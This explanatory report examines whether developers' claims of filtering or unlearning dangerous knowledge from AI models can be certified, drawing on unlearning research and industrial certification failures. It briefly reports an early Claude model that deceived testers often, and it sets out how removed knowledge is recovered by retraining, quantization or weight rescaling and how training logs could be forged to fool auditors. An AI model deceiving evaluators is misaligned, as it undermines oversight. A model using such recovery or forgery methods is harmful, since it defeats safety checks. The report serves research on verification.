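In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model, which anyone could then download and retrain. OpenAI described how it filtered the training data in one sentence of the model card. It reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to filter for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

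Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) add in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets. They expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology than o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two did about equally well. Other differences between the models may have hidden an effect, but a certifier who took the halving as evidence of lower ability would still have been wrong. OpenAI did not publish how much text the filter removed or what proportion it missed.

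Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that AI companies could do this kind of filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about it. They withhold details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions "rigorous filtering" and classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and its 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both mention filtering methods "including deduplication and classification". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published when Claude Opus 5 went on sale in the European Union, is a standard form with headings for data sources and processing. Its entry on illegal content is a single sentence that lists filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking but gives no amounts or error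 rates, although the model learned from more than ten trillion tokens of text.

Developers of specialised biology models have been more precise about what they left out. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genetic model Evo 2 exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the data for the protein model ESM3-open exclude a large set of viral proteins. A certifier can at least check the training data against exclusions this specific. But Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that Evo 2 still held information useful for the excluded tasks.

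An ability can also appear without specialised training. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld cybersecurity-focused training from Claude Opus 5. The model still found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in a test of software flaws, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. It was much worse at turning them into working attacks, succeeding in 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic had said of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, that any such skill probably came from its general capabilities. Withholding specialised training is a much weaker measure than data filtering, because ordinary text about programming stays in. But even an accurate record of it could lead a careless reader to conclude that the model lacked the skill.

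### Exclusions that did not work

The clearest disclosed failure concerns exam answers. Developers try to keep test questions out of the training data, because a model that has memorised the answers will get a misleadingly high score. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used three methods:

1. It removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test.
2. It removed documents if more than 40% of their 20-token sequences overlapped with a test.
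3. It removed documents with canary strings, which are distinctive markers that test authors add so that developers can find and exclude the text.

Anthropic's staff then searched the remaining data by hand and confirmed that contamination was low for many tests. But the data still contained rephrased questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, along with official solutions and model-written answers.

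The company noticed because the model gave a correct answer that did not follow from its working. At the end of one problem the model had to add 27,903 and 32,768, which makes 60,671, but it wrote 237, the right answer to the problem.

Test questions should be easier to exclude than a dangerous subject, because the developer has their exact text. A developer may try harder to exclude material about weapons, but it will not have a complete list of the ways someone could write about them.

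The Claude Opus 4 card describes a better-known case. The pretraining data included about 150,000 transcripts from a published experiment in which a fictional chicken company, Jones Foods, was supposedly involved in training the model. The transcripts lacked the instructions that explained the fiction, and an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote as if Jones Foods were real. Extra training largely but not completely stopped this behaviour. The case is not really a failed filter, because Anthropic does not describe an earlier attempt to exclude the transcripts and said only afterward that it was adding canary strings to them.

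In 2026, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally mentioned Jones Foods. The final version seldom did, but a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text indicated that the model still connected certain prompts with the story. It also connected them with the paper about the experiment, so excluding only the transcripts might not have been enough.

Keyword lists can also fail during testing. Anthropic had a blocklist for a web-search test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but an improved check later found 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic updated the list, reran those problems, and lowered the score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

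### Does anyone certify knowledge removal?

No certificate of knowledge removal appears to be in general use. One reason is probably the lack of an agreed way to verify unlearning, which Xue and colleagues describe. Some unlearning methods guarantee a mathematical limit on how far the result can be from a retrained model. This guarantee covers only the listed documents, so it has the same gap as exact unlearning.

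Outside reviews of a developer's tests come closest to certification. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user could achieve. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and told METR why it rejected the others. METR believed that OpenAI had at least partially addressed the six most urgent ones. The review helped improve the tests, but METR did not certify that OpenAI's data filter had removed anything.

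### Where the earlier failures could recur

Each type of failure in the earlier cases has a counterpart in knowledge removal.

| Earlier failure | Possible counterpart | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assessment described an older version of MCAS | Test results come from an earlier version of the model | Yes, but the developers disclosed it |
| Enron's controls existed mainly on paper | The filter skips some of the data | Known only for other training steps |
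| Wirecard's auditor relied on documents from the company and its trustee | The developer supplies the data counts and scores | Yes, as normal practice |
| Drug makers and laboratories invented test results | The developer invents filter scores or test results | No known case |
| PIP swapped the gel when inspectors were away | The developer trains on different data from those it showed the certifier | No known case |

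Of these certification failures, the outdated assessment has the best-documented match in AI. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which they considered similar in ability to the released one. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it deceived so often. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version, but believed from its own tests that the problem had largely gone. Unlike Boeing, OpenAI and Anthropic told readers which version the results described. Anthropic also revised a 2026 system card after changing some of the safeguards described in it.

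An old filter may also miss new research that uses terms it does not recognise. The filter that OpenAI reused from GPT-4o for gpt-oss was probably not badly out of date, because gpt-oss's knowledge ends in June 2024, about a month after GPT-4o came out.

Anthropic has disclosed two training steps that did not go as planned. While investigating why early versions of Claude Opus 4 obeyed harmful instructions, it found that it had mistakenly left out the only dataset meant to train the model on such instructions. With Claude Opus 4.6, it tried to avoid rewarding or penalising the model for what it wrote in its private reasoning, but a technical error caused this to happen in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes.

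If a similar fault made a filter skip 0.01% of the documents in the billion-document example, it would skip 100,000. A random 100,000 would include only about ten on the banned subject, but a software fault might skip a single source, such as an archive of biology papers, which could contain many more.

Outsiders nearly always get their evidence about training data from the developer. METR also relied on OpenAI to learn which of its recommendations the company had adopted, though there is no sign that OpenAI misled it. Wirecard's auditor could have written to the bank, but a developer usually holds the only complete record of its training data.

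Invented results are so far only a possibility. Chen and colleagues published a result that made their best classifier look bad, which a dishonest developer would have hidden. But theirs was a research project, and no sale depended on the outcome, as sales did for the generic drug makers. Xue and colleagues cite research showing that a provider can secretly keep the data it claims to have removed and pass some verification checks.

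No developer is known to have swapped datasets deliberately, but developers would have opportunities to do so. Some of the data for Claude Opus 5 dated from July 2026, the month of its release, and could include conversations users had agreed to share and material derived from employees' use of internal models. An auditor who inspected the main dataset in the spring would not have seen these additions.

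A dataset swap would also be harder to trace than PIP's gel swap, which left a gap in the company's purchases of the approved gel. Copying a dataset costs little and involves no supplier. The closest equivalent to PIP's purchase records would be a log of the files the training program read, and the developer keeps that log too.

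## Does a removal carried out as documented leave the knowledge in the model?

The model may still hold the knowledge even if the developer's file is accurate and the developer followed every step in it, because the procedure may not work. Researchers can check this by following a removal method faithfully and then examining the model. After unlearning, models usually stop giving the answers but keep most of the knowledge. Models trained on filtered data do better, although researchers disagree about how much.

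### The relearning test

A relearning test checks whether an unlearned model still has the knowledge by training it further on the subject. If the knowledge remains, the model should regain it faster than it could learn it from scratch. Asking the model more exam questions would not show whether the knowledge remains, because unlearning trains it to fail such questions.

The difficulty is that the extra training may simply teach the model the missing facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, got around this by training on some facts and testing on others:

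1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Ask it about the remaining fifth.

The retraining contains no clue to the remaining facts. If the model now gets them right, they must have been in its weights all along.

The main experiments used Llama 3, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. Each test had 628 questions for retraining and 157 for the exam. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal activity on text about the banned subject. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger limited the strength of each method so that accuracy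 on other subjects fell by no more than 5%.

Deeb and Roger found that unlearning lowered a model's accuracy on the targeted facts, but retraining it on four-fifths of those facts raised its accuracy on the remaining fifth. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy on that fifth was at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. In one test, they applied the unlearning method RMU so strongly that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge.

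The 88% includes lucky guesses, but these make little difference. If the original model scored 80% on four-choice questions, the unlearned model would score 88% of that, or about 70%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model would still have about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

The test also needs a control, because the retraining might make a model better at answering test questions or reveal a pattern in the answers. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen them. Its best score on the birth years left out of the retraining was 31.2%, not far above guessing. Retraining therefore could not have produced the large recoveries by itself, at least for facts as unrelated to each other as these.

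The invented birthdays also produced the main exception. When the researchers taught a model the birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, roughly what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added late in training are shallower and easier to remove. A developer that demonstrates a method on planted facts may therefore make it look more effective than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

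Failing to recover knowledge does not prove it is gone. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts would not uncover the others. The researchers tried to create a hard case by storing birthdays in the first half of the model's layers and hiding them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test also requires independent facts, so it does not suit a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest.

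### Knowledge that returns without retraining

Developers often compress a model to run on cheaper hardware. A common method, quantization, stores each weight less precisely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can undo unlearning by accident.

"Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization" tested models that had been made to unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight, which allows each weight only 16 values. Compression to 8 bits changed little.

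The cause is rounding. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. Four-bit compression then rounds every weight to a multiple of 25, and 8-bit compression rounds to a multiple of about 1.56. If unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33, the effect is as follows:

| Storage | Original weight | Weight after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 30 | 33 |
| 8 bits | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| 4 bits | 25 | 25 |

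At 4 bits the change disappears. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, a change of 3 has a 12% chance (3/25) of making a weight round to a different value. Unlearning methods deliberately make small changes to avoid damaging the model's other abilities, so the compressed unlearned model is much like the compressed original.

Zhang and colleagues also compressed a model trained without the novels. Its score for reproducing their text went from 14.3 to 13.6, so compression does not create such knowledge. Knowledge that reappears after compression is therefore even clearer evidence of incomplete removal than knowledge that reappears in a relearning test. Compression could also mislead a certifier, because a developer could honestly report tests of the full-precision model and then release a compressed version that behaves differently.

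This weakness may be fixable. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. With one method, the score for reproducing the novels then barely changed after compression (16.6 before and 16.4 after). With another, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before compression. *QUAIL* (2026) traces the weakness to the same rounding problem, and *KUDA* (2026) reports a newer method with no evident recovery of the knowledge after low-bit compression. But a method that survives compression may still fail a relearning test.

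### Have newer unlearning methods solved the problem?

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in experiments, further training consistently restored a significant portion of the knowledge a model had unlearned. Sometimes this works even when the new training is unrelated to the removed subject. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) treats such recoveries as a sign that a method has suppressed the information without erasing it, and presents a method that resists them better than competing methods do.

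Other newer methods have also made progress. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested one on a model with seven billion weights, using WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology. After an older unlearning method, the model scored 26%, about the same as guessing. Three passes of relearning raised the score to 51%, and in a separate test, relearning from 60 samples raised it to 63%. With the newer method added, the model scored 36% after relearning from 60 samples, which is a large improvement but still above guessing.

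*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test to compare models that had nearly the same accuracy before being retrained. The newer method still allowed less recovery, so its advantage did not come from a different starting accuracy. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than older methods, but not as well as training a model from scratch without the data. Training from scratch is the right comparison because it shows how quickly a model learns the material for the first time.

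A method can hide knowledge without removing it. In one comparison in *BLADE* (2026), a new method had an average leakage score of 0.01, while seven others scored between 0.6 and 1.8. Yet both the new method and its closest rival performed worse when the models were retrained on the forget set. Because the forget set contains the removed facts, this test cannot show, without a control, whether a model recovered the old knowledge or learned it again.

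*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models, using three ways of recovering the knowledge. It found the methods vulnerable and identified a trade-off among forgetting, general usefulness and resistance to recovery. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) proposes a check that takes less compute because it needs no retraining. The tester puts related questions and background text before each exam question to see whether they prompt the model to answer.

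Most reports of progress come from researchers testing their own methods, and a more determined attacker may recover more of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, an earlier method designed to resist harmful retraining. After an extensive search for training settings, they recovered about as much accuracy as they got by retraining the original model. Newer methods seem to leave less knowledge behind, but nobody has shown that any of them leaves a large model with no more knowledge of the material than if it had never been trained on it.

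### Models that never read the material

Filtering the training data avoids having to remove knowledge from a trained model. The best-known evidence comes from the Deep Ignorance models, which O'Brien and colleagues trained with and without weapons-related biology in the data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on up to 305 million tokens about the missing subject, in up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. The researchers report that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than models with circuit breaking, the related method that disrupts a trained model's handling of harmful text.

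In a milder test, which reveals more about residual knowledge, the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect. Such text could hardly have taught a model specialised biology, so the circuit-broken model must have kept the knowledge. The filtered models' scores on the missing subject did not improve, apparently because they had little knowledge to recover.

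Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. Choosing the longest answer to every WMDP-Bio question scores 46%, without any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version of the exam that scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. When the researchers directly altered the models' internal activity, scores rose on the multiple-choice version but not on the version with separately scored answers, which suggests that the models were using exam shortcuts.

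The researchers tried to go further than filtering by training models on deliberately false text about the subject, expecting this to suppress the true facts. It often raised the filtered models' exam scores instead, perhaps because the models learned cues from the false text that helped with the exam.

A filtered model can also still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a Claude model wrote about the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied abstract. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right document may not need the model. That is reasonable when the answer is in one passage, but less reassuring if a more capable model can combine many documents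 that its user does not understand.

### How costly is filtering to undo?

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that undoing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting the text may be harder. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and text on genuinely dangerous material may be even harder to produce.

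Research suggests that filtering is also cheap to undo in protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports experiments on models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some of them trained without viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, with little effect on other proteins. But training on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest models, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost about $47 to $79.

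The researchers supplied the excluded proteins again, so that recovery shows that the models could learn the material with little effort, not that the filter had left the knowledge in. A certifier needs a relearning test with a control to find out whether a filter worked, and an estimate of the total resources required, including data, to judge what a thief or a hostile user could achieve.

Several results suggest that filtering works better on larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The effect on retraining is less clear. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, undoing the token filter on the largest models took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU. Undoing a filter that removed whole documents, as the Deep Ignorance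 filter did, took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU.

The most promising addition to filtering is to work against the knowledge while the model is still learning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting more of it. Results for their largest models, with about one billion weights, were as follows:

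| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Recovery took about 20 times as much training with suppression as with document filtering alone, compared with three times in the smallest models. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and every model caught up.

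These numbers are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance experiments, but the two measures are different. A model can get better at predicting medical articles partly by picking up their style, which would not help it much in an exam. Glarou and Jaggi's figures are good for ranking the methods but may greatly understate how much text a model would need to learn the facts.

### The challenge to Deep Ignorance

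In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* whether filtering had made the Deep Ignorance models resistant to tampering at all. They used the fact that a language model multiplies certain pairs of weights together. Multiplying one set by eight and dividing the other by eight leaves the products and the model's answers unchanged. But further training then changes the weights at different rates, so the model may learn faster or slower.

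The researchers rescaled the models in this way and trained them on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps, with three runs of each:

| Model | Scaling factor | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | None | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance was an artefact of how the model's weights were scaled. Their results on training questions support this, but a model can memorise those questions. On held-out questions, rescaling reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from about 15 points to 6. With only three runs, the remaining 6 points could be chance or a real effect of filtering. The attack was also much shorter than the original attack, which ran for 10,000 steps. The results therefore cast serious doubt on the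 size of filtering's advantage but don't show that it is zero.

The slowed-down unfiltered model may matter more to a certifier. It was trained on all the material, but after rescaling and retraining it did worse on held-out questions than the filtered model. Slow relearning by itself is therefore poor evidence that knowledge is missing. Asking the model ordinary questions before retraining would help in this case, because rescaling alone does not change its answers.

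### What counts as removal?

Researchers use "removal" to mean at least three things: that the model doesn't show the knowledge in its answers, that it lacks the knowledge, or that the knowledge is hard to restore.

Deeb and Roger define what it means for a model to lack a fact. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had said so. If a method truly removes the date, the weights afterward should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Mathematically, the mutual information between the final weights and the date is zero, so even someone who could read the weights perfectly would learn nothing about the date.

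Exact unlearning does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone, because an unlisted document may also contain the same fact, such as a date. The definition of removal works only for facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge, and nobody can check directly whether a large model meets it. A relearning test gives an approximate answer.

Rosati and colleagues use a very small model to show that knowledge can be easy to restore even when a model lacks it. The model has a single weight, *a*. Given an input *x* of either 1 or −1, it outputs *ax*, and the right answer is *x*. Setting *a* to 0 removes all information, because the model then outputs 0 for every input. But the model's structure still suits the task, and one training step is enough to restore the right answers. The training error is ½(*a* − 1)², whose slope at 0 is −1, so a step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, where the model makes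 no errors.

A model can also keep knowledge that seems to be gone. In another of their examples, a one-weight model learns a secret value, either 1 or −1, and then trains repeatedly on the value 0. With a step size of 0.1 and 50 later steps, the weight shrinks to about ±0.0005 (0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰). The model's answer is then close to zero, but the weight's sign still reveals the secret.

The main cases compare as follows:

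| Model | Hides the knowledge? | Lacks it? | Costly to restore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 after unlearning | Mostly | No | No |
| Filtered Deep Ignorance model | Mostly | Probably, for most facts | Disputed |
| Unfiltered model with rescaled weights | No | No | Slower, unless the attacker reverses the scaling |
| One-weight model set to 0 | Yes | Yes | No |

Which meaning matters depends partly on who can change the model. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so the cost of restoring the knowledge is crucial, and that cost falls as computing gets cheaper. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, users may only be able to send it prompts. Hiding the knowledge could then be enough if no prompt could bring it out, but no tester can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require full removal, but they prefer it because tests have tended to overestimate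 how well models hide knowledge.

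## Can tests of the finished product replace the process record?

Certifiers accepted the files on the 737 MAX, Wirecard's cash and the PIP implants, and language models that went through unlearning exactly as documented still held most of the knowledge meant to be removed. Even so, certifiers should not ignore records and rely only on tests. Product tests have also failed badly, sometimes without any dishonesty, and some claims about a product concern its history, which examining the product may not settle.

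### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Every new car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets pollution limits. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official test for years. The test is done in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure how much diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. Two of the cars also went through the official test at the state's laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides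 (NOx), which harm the lungs, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | Within the limit, except for about 10 times the limit on hilly roads | Not tested |

Thompson and colleagues identified the cars only as A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two worst emitters were Volkswagens, and a presentation by West Virginia University (2019) lists all three models.

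The researchers could rule out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. Cold engines usually emit more NOx, and the laboratory test includes a cold start while the road tests began with warm engines, so the road results should have been better, if anything.

The Volkswagens had software that detected the official test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure, which together matched the official procedure. A test has to follow a fixed procedure to treat all carmakers alike, but this also makes it easy to recognise.

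The road measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause, and Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) investigated further and demanded an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States, some of which emitted up to 40 times the limit. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

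Supporters of testing can fairly reply that a better test exposed the fraud without an inspector having to read any files. The university received only about $69,000 for the work. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on one predictable test than against testing in general. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its checks.

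Even the road tests could have missed the problem. The researchers drove the Passat for nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. But on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, they were below the limit, so the car would have passed a spot check done only on such roads. An engineer who read the car's software might have found the cheating without having to choose the right road, although Volkswagen had good reason to hide or disguise that code.

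### An impurity that no required test covered

A test can also fail without any deception. In 2018, drug companies in Europe and the United States recalled tablets of valsartan, a common blood-pressure medicine, because they contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in humans. The tablets had met their specification, which set limits for strength and for the impurities chemists expected. NDMA was not one of those impurities, so none of the required tests covered it.

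The NDMA came from a manufacturing change. Some years earlier, Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese maker of the active ingredient, had switched to a process that used the solvent dimethylformamide and, at a later stage, sodium nitrite. The solvent can contain or release small amounts of dimethylamine, which can react with nitrite to form NDMA.

Running the required tests on more tablets would not have helped, because every tablet ever made could have passed them. A description of the new process named the chemicals involved, and a chemist who asked what else those chemicals could produce might have realised that NDMA was possible and tested for it.

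This case supports the value of records better than the Volkswagen case does, because the useful clue was in the process and the product test depended on that clue. But the manufacturer had a description of its process and still missed the danger. The record could help only if someone examined it for unexpected reactions as well as for compliance.

### Why weights cannot prove that data were removed

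Some claims about an AI model cannot be verified by testing the finished model, even in principle. Suppose a patient asks a developer to remove her medical record from a model, and the developer says it has done so. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can prove this from the model's weights, because different data can produce the same weights.

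This is because at each step of training, the computer takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average. If three examples would change a weight by 2, 4 and 6, the average is 4. Three others that would change it by 3, 4 and 5 also average 4. The weight ends up the same, so no one can tell from it which three examples the developer used.

A real model has many weights, so an exact match is less likely, but averages over large batches tend to be close. Let σ² be the total variance of the changes that single examples would make, and *b* the number of examples in a batch. The chance that a batch's average is at least ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(*b*ε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is at most 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two batches whose averages are within ε of the mean differ by at most 2ε, so large batches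 drawn from the same source are often nearly interchangeable.

This undermines approximate unlearning, which is usually judged by how close the model is to a retrained one. If the existing weights could have come from other data, the developer can meet that standard without changing the model.

A training log doesn't solve the problem either. The log lists the batches and the weights saved during training, so that an auditor can repeat each step. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies. A dishonest developer already has the genuine log and would only need to falsify the steps that involved the deleted record. In experiments with a small network that reads handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches that reproduced single training steps with an error of about 0.000001.

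They conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it used a particular unlearning algorithm, and that the algorithm must be open to outside scrutiny. This is the strongest argument against relying on tests alone, at least for claims about data. It also weakens the case for relying on ordinary records, because the log that seems to document the procedure may be false.

The practical threat is less certain than the mathematics. The experiments covered individual steps of a very small network, and Thudi and colleagues accept that stricter checks might catch their substitutions. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) sets a limit on how common suitable substitute data can be. The limit shrinks as ε^((*d*−*r*)/2), where ε is the permitted error, *d* is the number of dimensions of the data, and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model and data. If *d* − *r* is 10, a permitted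 error 100 times smaller makes the limit 10 billion times smaller. The paper also cites work that found an exact match unrealistic when computers do the arithmetic with a fixed number of digits.

Substitutes may therefore be very rare among all possible datasets, but a dishonest developer would search for a good one rather than pick data at random. *The Measure of Deception* still describes forged training histories as a serious threat to genuine unlearning.

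### Proving that the procedure ran

If the claim has to be about the procedure, the certifier needs something better than a log that the developer can rewrite. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, propose a cryptographic proof. It works in four steps:

1. The developer and the people who supply the data agree on the programs for training and unlearning.
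2. The developer publishes hashes of the model and the training data. A hash is a short digital fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same one.
3. After each round of training or unlearning, the developer publishes a proof that it ran the agreed program on data that match the hashes.
4. For each deleted record, the developer proves that the record is no longer in the training set. Later proofs show that it has not come back.

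Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the data or the weights, which would suit a developer that wants to keep its filter terms secret. A certifier could also have an independent auditor check the proofs on everyone's behalf.

The proofs would rule out several of the earlier failures. If the cryptography is sound, a developer could not skip the unlearning program, run it on a different dataset or backdate the result. In principle, a similar proof could show that a filter had screened every document and that the model had learned only from those that passed.

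A dishonest developer could also put a deleted record back under a new identity, which would be hard to distinguish from an honest user happening to supply the same data. The proof does not establish which model answers users' questions, so the developer could unlearn the data from one model and keep running another. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, for which other researchers have proposed proofs.

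The agreed procedure may also be weak. One unlearning method that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested records how each example changed the weights, then subtracts the changes from the deleted examples. But the subtraction does not undo those examples' influence on later training steps. The proof would still correctly confirm that the developer had done the subtraction. Someone could likewise prove that a developer had faithfully run an unlearning method that relearning tests have shown to leave most of the knowledge in place. Boeing and the FAA also followed the certification process for the MAX, and proving it would not have made the aircraft safer.

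Computing time is the most immediate obstacle. For a network with only four neurons in its middle layer and 100 training examples, producing the proof of training took 24 minutes and checking it took almost seven. The Deep Ignorance models had billions of weights. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not try to make their proofs as fast as possible. They suggest that secure hardware could run the training and sign the result instead, but the certifier would then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

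*zkUnlearner* (2025) continues research on such proofs with a framework based on zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal only that a statement is true. The framework adds defences against two published ways of substituting training batches.

### Comparing the model before and after

Later work has found that a provider can deceive those who verify unlearning. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, propose examining the model's internal representations instead of relying on its answers. Internal representations are the long lists of numbers a model computes between receiving an image and naming what it shows. If a model has really unlearned some images, its representations of them should change more than those of images it was supposed to keep.

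The method runs the original model and the unlearned model on both sets of images and measures four kinds of change:

- which internal units respond to an image;
- how far the whole representation moves;
- which other images have the most similar representations;
- how closely the image still resembles others in its class.

It accepts the unlearning only if at least two of these changes are clearly larger for the forgotten images than chance would explain.

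Zhou and colleagues tested this verification method on three image collections with six unlearning methods, including full retraining. On average, the verifier accepted 98.9% of genuine unlearning runs when the request was to forget a whole class, such as every picture of one person, and 94.9% when it was to forget individual images. It rejected more than 99% of deceptive submissions.

The results are impressive, but the method often accepts incomplete removal. In one experiment, the researchers retrained models after removing only three-quarters of the images they were meant to forget. The verifier still accepted 84% of these models when the task was to forget whole classes, and 65% when it was to forget individual images. If the material to be forgotten were about weapons, the remaining quarter might be enough to teach a model the subject.

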